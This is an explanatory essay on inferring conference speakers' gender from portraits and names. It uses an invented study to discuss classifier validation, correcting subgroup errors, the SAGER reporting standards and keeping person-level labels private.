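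The team could also take gender from speakers' biographies. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes guidance for library cataloguers that accepts the pronouns in an author's own biography as evidence of gender, but not names or photographs. Suppose 30% of the association's speakers had such a biography in 2016–2020 and 60% in 2021–2025. If women are more likely than men to supply one, the change in coverage could distort the trend. Coverage also changed in *Gender representation in leadership and speaking roles at rehabilitation medicine conferences*, where researchers could identify the gender of 53% of participants in 2000 but over 90% from 2010. The team keeps the biographies as a check on its other labels.

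The remaining option is perceived gender, which coders can judge from the portrait and name on the website. It is an imperfect substitute for what the association promised, and the researchers have to say so in the paper.

At 12.5 cents per portrait, three coders could label a random 2,000 portraits for $250. This would measure the rise to within about four points, which is too imprecise to show that a six-point rise exceeded the four-point target. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 5,750 portraits and cost about $720, while labelling every portrait would cost $2,500. Hand labelling is feasible on this scale. In *Proportion of Female Speakers at Academic Medical Conferences Across Multiple Specialties*, Arora, Kaur and colleagues (2020) assigned a gender to 23,440 speakers from names and pictures, and used a name-lookup tool for only 51 of them.

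A team should use coders alone if it can afford the $720, but this one can't, so it plans to run an open-source classifier on its own computer and use the 2,000 coded portraits as a validation sample.

### Whether the benefit justifies the labels

Another estimate of the share of women among speakers would add little by itself. Arora and colleagues found 30.1% at 98 medical conferences, and *Gender disparity in prestigious speaking roles* reports 30.2% over ten years of conferences on gambling. The invented study is more useful because the association has agreed to change how it selects speakers if the study finds that it missed its target. If nobody would act on the result, the case for labelling 20,000 people without asking them would be weak.

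Some researchers, such as Rasmussen and colleagues, would still refuse to assign gender this way. Lockhart and colleagues also list refusal first among their five principles. They point out that scholars are generally content not to infer disability or sexuality from names, however useful it might be.

The strongest objection to the study is that it will mislabel some speakers. If 1% are non-binary, that is about 200 people. The team can't prevent this, so it asks the association to email every speaker it can reach, explain the study and leave out anyone who objects. Even if most speakers ignore the email, which would make it a poor survey, those who mind can still opt out. Speakers who don't reply have not consented, and the team doesn't claim they have.

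On balance, the study is narrowly defensible. It would not be if the association already had speakers' own answers about their gender and could supply totals from them.

### Results that would make the team stop

The team writes down its stopping rules before anyone labels a portrait, because it will be harder to abandon the study later:

- **The coded sample is enough.** If the 2,000 portraits show a rise of 12 points, the team has its answer and doesn't run the classifier.
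- **Too many portraits are missing.** Suppose 40% of the speakers in 2016 had no portrait, and coders saw 30% of the others as women. The share among all speakers could then be anywhere from 18% to 58%.
- **The classifier is too weak.** If its recall for women or men is below 85% in either half of the decade, the team spends the rest of its money on coders instead.
- **Many speakers object.** If more than 2% ask to be left out, the team stops and discusses the study with the association's members.

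None of these happens, and the team gets the following results:

| Share perceived as women | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders, 2,000 portraits | 27.0% | 33.0% | 6.0 ± 3.8 |
| Classifier, all portraits, uncorrected | 25.6% | 33.8% | 8.2 |
| Classifier, all portraits, corrected | 27.3% | 33.5% | 6.2 ± 1.4 |

In the coded sample from 2016–2020, the classifier labelled 25.3% of people "woman" and the coders 27.0%, so the team adds 1.7 percentage points to the classifier's figure for that period. The team subtracts 0.3 points for 2021–2025. The classifier correctly labelled only 90% of the women in the older, smaller portraits but 98% in the newer ones. Without the correction, the paper would have overstated the rise in the share of women by two points.

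### What the paper must report

| Item | Entry in the invented paper | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of gender | Perceived gender, judged by three coders from portrait and name | The result doesn't measure identity |
| What was counted | Appearances, so someone who spoke in three years counts three times | A few frequent speakers can affect the share |
| Tool | Name, version, date of use, threshold and cropping method | Another version may give other labels |
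| Errors by group | Recall for women and men, by period and region of employer | Uneven errors can create a trend |
| Estimates | Uncorrected and corrected, with margins of error | Readers can see how much depends on the correction |
| People left out | 800 without a portrait, 50 who objected | They may differ from the rest |
| Difficult cases | 150 faces the detector missed, which coders labelled; 1% of the coded sample "unclear" | Software would otherwise drop or guess them |
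| Basis for using the photographs | Website's terms, ethics decision, legal basis and notice to speakers | Readers can judge whether the use was fair |

A paper should give counts as well as percentages. Arora and colleagues excluded 126 speakers whose gender they could not identify and reported this as 0.005%. The correct figure is about 0.5%, which readers can work out only because they also gave the count.

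Researchers should also report how many labels were difficult to assign. In *Female presenters and session chairs at four major orthopaedic congresses*, observers judged names first, then used a lookup service, then searched online until every appearance had a male or female label. This method left no category for people whose gender remained uncertain.

The share of women also needs a benchmark. In the study by Arora and colleagues, women made up 26% of speakers at the European paediatrics conference but 61% of the specialty. At the UK cardiothoracic surgery conference they made up 12% of speakers, which was three times their share of the specialty. The invented paper should compare its figures with the share of women among the association's members, and report whether the membership records give sex or gender identity.

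Many papers omit even the source of their gender labels. Pinney and colleagues coded 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems from 2017 to 2021, excluding workshop summaries, and found that 73 used a gender variable. Sixty-two of the 73 treated gender as binary without comment, and none had a category that affirmed non-binary identities. Gender came from self-identification in 53 papers, human annotators in 16 and inference in 7, and some papers used more than one method.

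The figure of 53 may be too high. Pinney and colleagues often had to work out the source from context, and they counted some public datasets as self-reported because that seemed a safe assumption. One person coded all the papers, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The published categories account for only 572 of the 598. Still, the review supports its main recommendation to document the categories, the source of the labels and the kind of gender they record.

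### Wording the finding

"AI analysis shows that 33.8% of speakers are now women, up from 25.6%" would be a poor summary of the invented study because it presents perceived gender as identity, uses the uncorrected figures and gives no margin of error.

A better version would be: "People perceived as women made up 33.5% of speakers with portraits in 2021–2025, up from 27.3% in 2016–2020. The rise of 6.2 percentage points has a margin of error of 1.4 points." The team can add that the association appears to have met its target, if perceived gender is a good guide to speakers' own gender.

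The biographies help test that condition. Suppose 900 people in the coded sample had biographies with pronouns, and the coders' labels matched "she" or "he" for 890 of them. The paper can report this as evidence that the two measures agree closely for speakers who supply a biography. If four of the other ten used "they", the paper should say so, but it can't treat four in 900 as the share of non-binary speakers.

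The title, abstract and press release need the same careful wording as the main text, since many readers will see nothing else. "Female" is best avoided throughout, because readers may take it to mean sex.

### Why errors by subgroup matter

Lockhart and colleagues use data on names to argue for reporting errors by subgroup. They compared the labels from four tools with the genders that 19,924 authors reported. Genderize, the most popular tool, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong for 43% of Chinese women, 13% of Chinese men and every non-binary person. Accepting only labels with at least 99% confidence did not remove the large differences between groups.

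Such differences can create a false trend. Suppose 40% of a conference's Chinese speakers are women. At these error rates, Genderize would label only 31% of them as women. If Chinese speakers grew from 5% to 25% of the programme, and the tool labelled everyone else correctly, its errors alone would lower the measured share of women by about two points.

A single correction may not solve this, because the errors don't always have the same direction. Women made up 76% of the Chinese people Genderize misgendered, but only 46% of the Japanese people it misgendered. Lockhart and colleagues therefore recommend using such labels only for aggregate estimates, and checking them on the population being studied. They advise against using inferred gender as a variable in a regression, though corrections based on a random validation sample partly address that objection.

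The percentages don't apply to photographs. Many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in Latin letters, a problem portraits don't have. But classifiers do worse in other cases, such as when hair is short or the picture is small. The invented study compares recall by region of employer, which is in the programme, so nobody has to infer a speaker's race.

### When a result can't be repeated

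A company can change its model or withdraw its gender labels, as Google did in 2020, and outsiders often can't find out what changed. Lockhart and colleagues call Genderize's data a proprietary black box.

An update to the classifier during a study can do more damage than one afterwards. Suppose a team labels its portraits in order of year, and an update halfway through the work raises recall for women from 90% to 98%. If 30% of the speakers are women throughout, the share labelled "woman" will rise by 2.4 points. Processing the portraits in random order prevents an update from looking like a change over time. The team can also run the same 200 portraits at the start and end to see whether any labels change.

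The team in the invented study avoids most of this by keeping a copy of its classifier, together with the code, settings and versions of the supporting software. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* similarly advises researchers who infer gender from names to report the tool's configuration, its confidence threshold and how they handled unclassified people. Websites also change, so the team keeps an encrypted copy of the portraits until a fixed deletion date.

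### What journals ask for

The best-known reporting rules are the SAGER (Sex and Gender Equity in Research) guidelines. EASE estimates in *10th anniversary celebrations of the publication of the SAGER guidelines* (2026) that 9,000 journals have adopted them. Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016), in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*, ask researchers to keep sex and gender distinct, justify excluding either women or men, and report results separately for each. Van Epps (2022), in *SAGER guidelines checklist*, also asks how the study defined sex or gender and requires a complete breakdown of every category considered.

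The invented paper can meet these requirements without being a good paper. The requirements don't include recall figures or a correction for wrong labels, and the original guidelines make no explicit recommendations about gender-diverse people. Many items apply only "if appropriate", and adoption by a journal doesn't guarantee compliance. *Aus cancer trials still ignore sex and gender data* (Chapman, 2026) describes a study that found patchy use of the guidelines in Australian cancer trials.

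In the SAGER guidelines, Heidari and colleagues recommend that raw data always be published disaggregated by sex and gender, which could cause harm if a team applied it literally. The Nature Portfolio journals have a safer rule. *Raising the bar on sex and gender reporting in research* (2022) calls for disaggregated data where people have consented to the reporting and sharing of individual-level data, which the speakers in the invented study have not done.

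### Why person-level labels stay private

Releasing a file with a label for each speaker would make public a guess about the gender of some 20,000 named people. In the coded sample, the classifier's label differed from the coders' on 48 of 2,000 portraits, so the full file would contain about 480 such errors. The file could also expose people whose labels were right. If someone's label changed from "man" in 2017 to "woman" in 2023, a reader might infer that she is transgender.

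The team publishes its code, the counts for each year and a confusion matrix for each period. It does not publish individual records, even with the names removed, because the year, session and employer can identify a speaker. It merges or hides groups of fewer than ten people, the limit Lockhart and colleagues used in their figures. Lockhart and colleagues also kept their survey responses private but released their code and the data behind the figures. While the portraits are still online, anyone who doubts the invented study's labels can draw a new sample from the association's website and have coders label it for $250.
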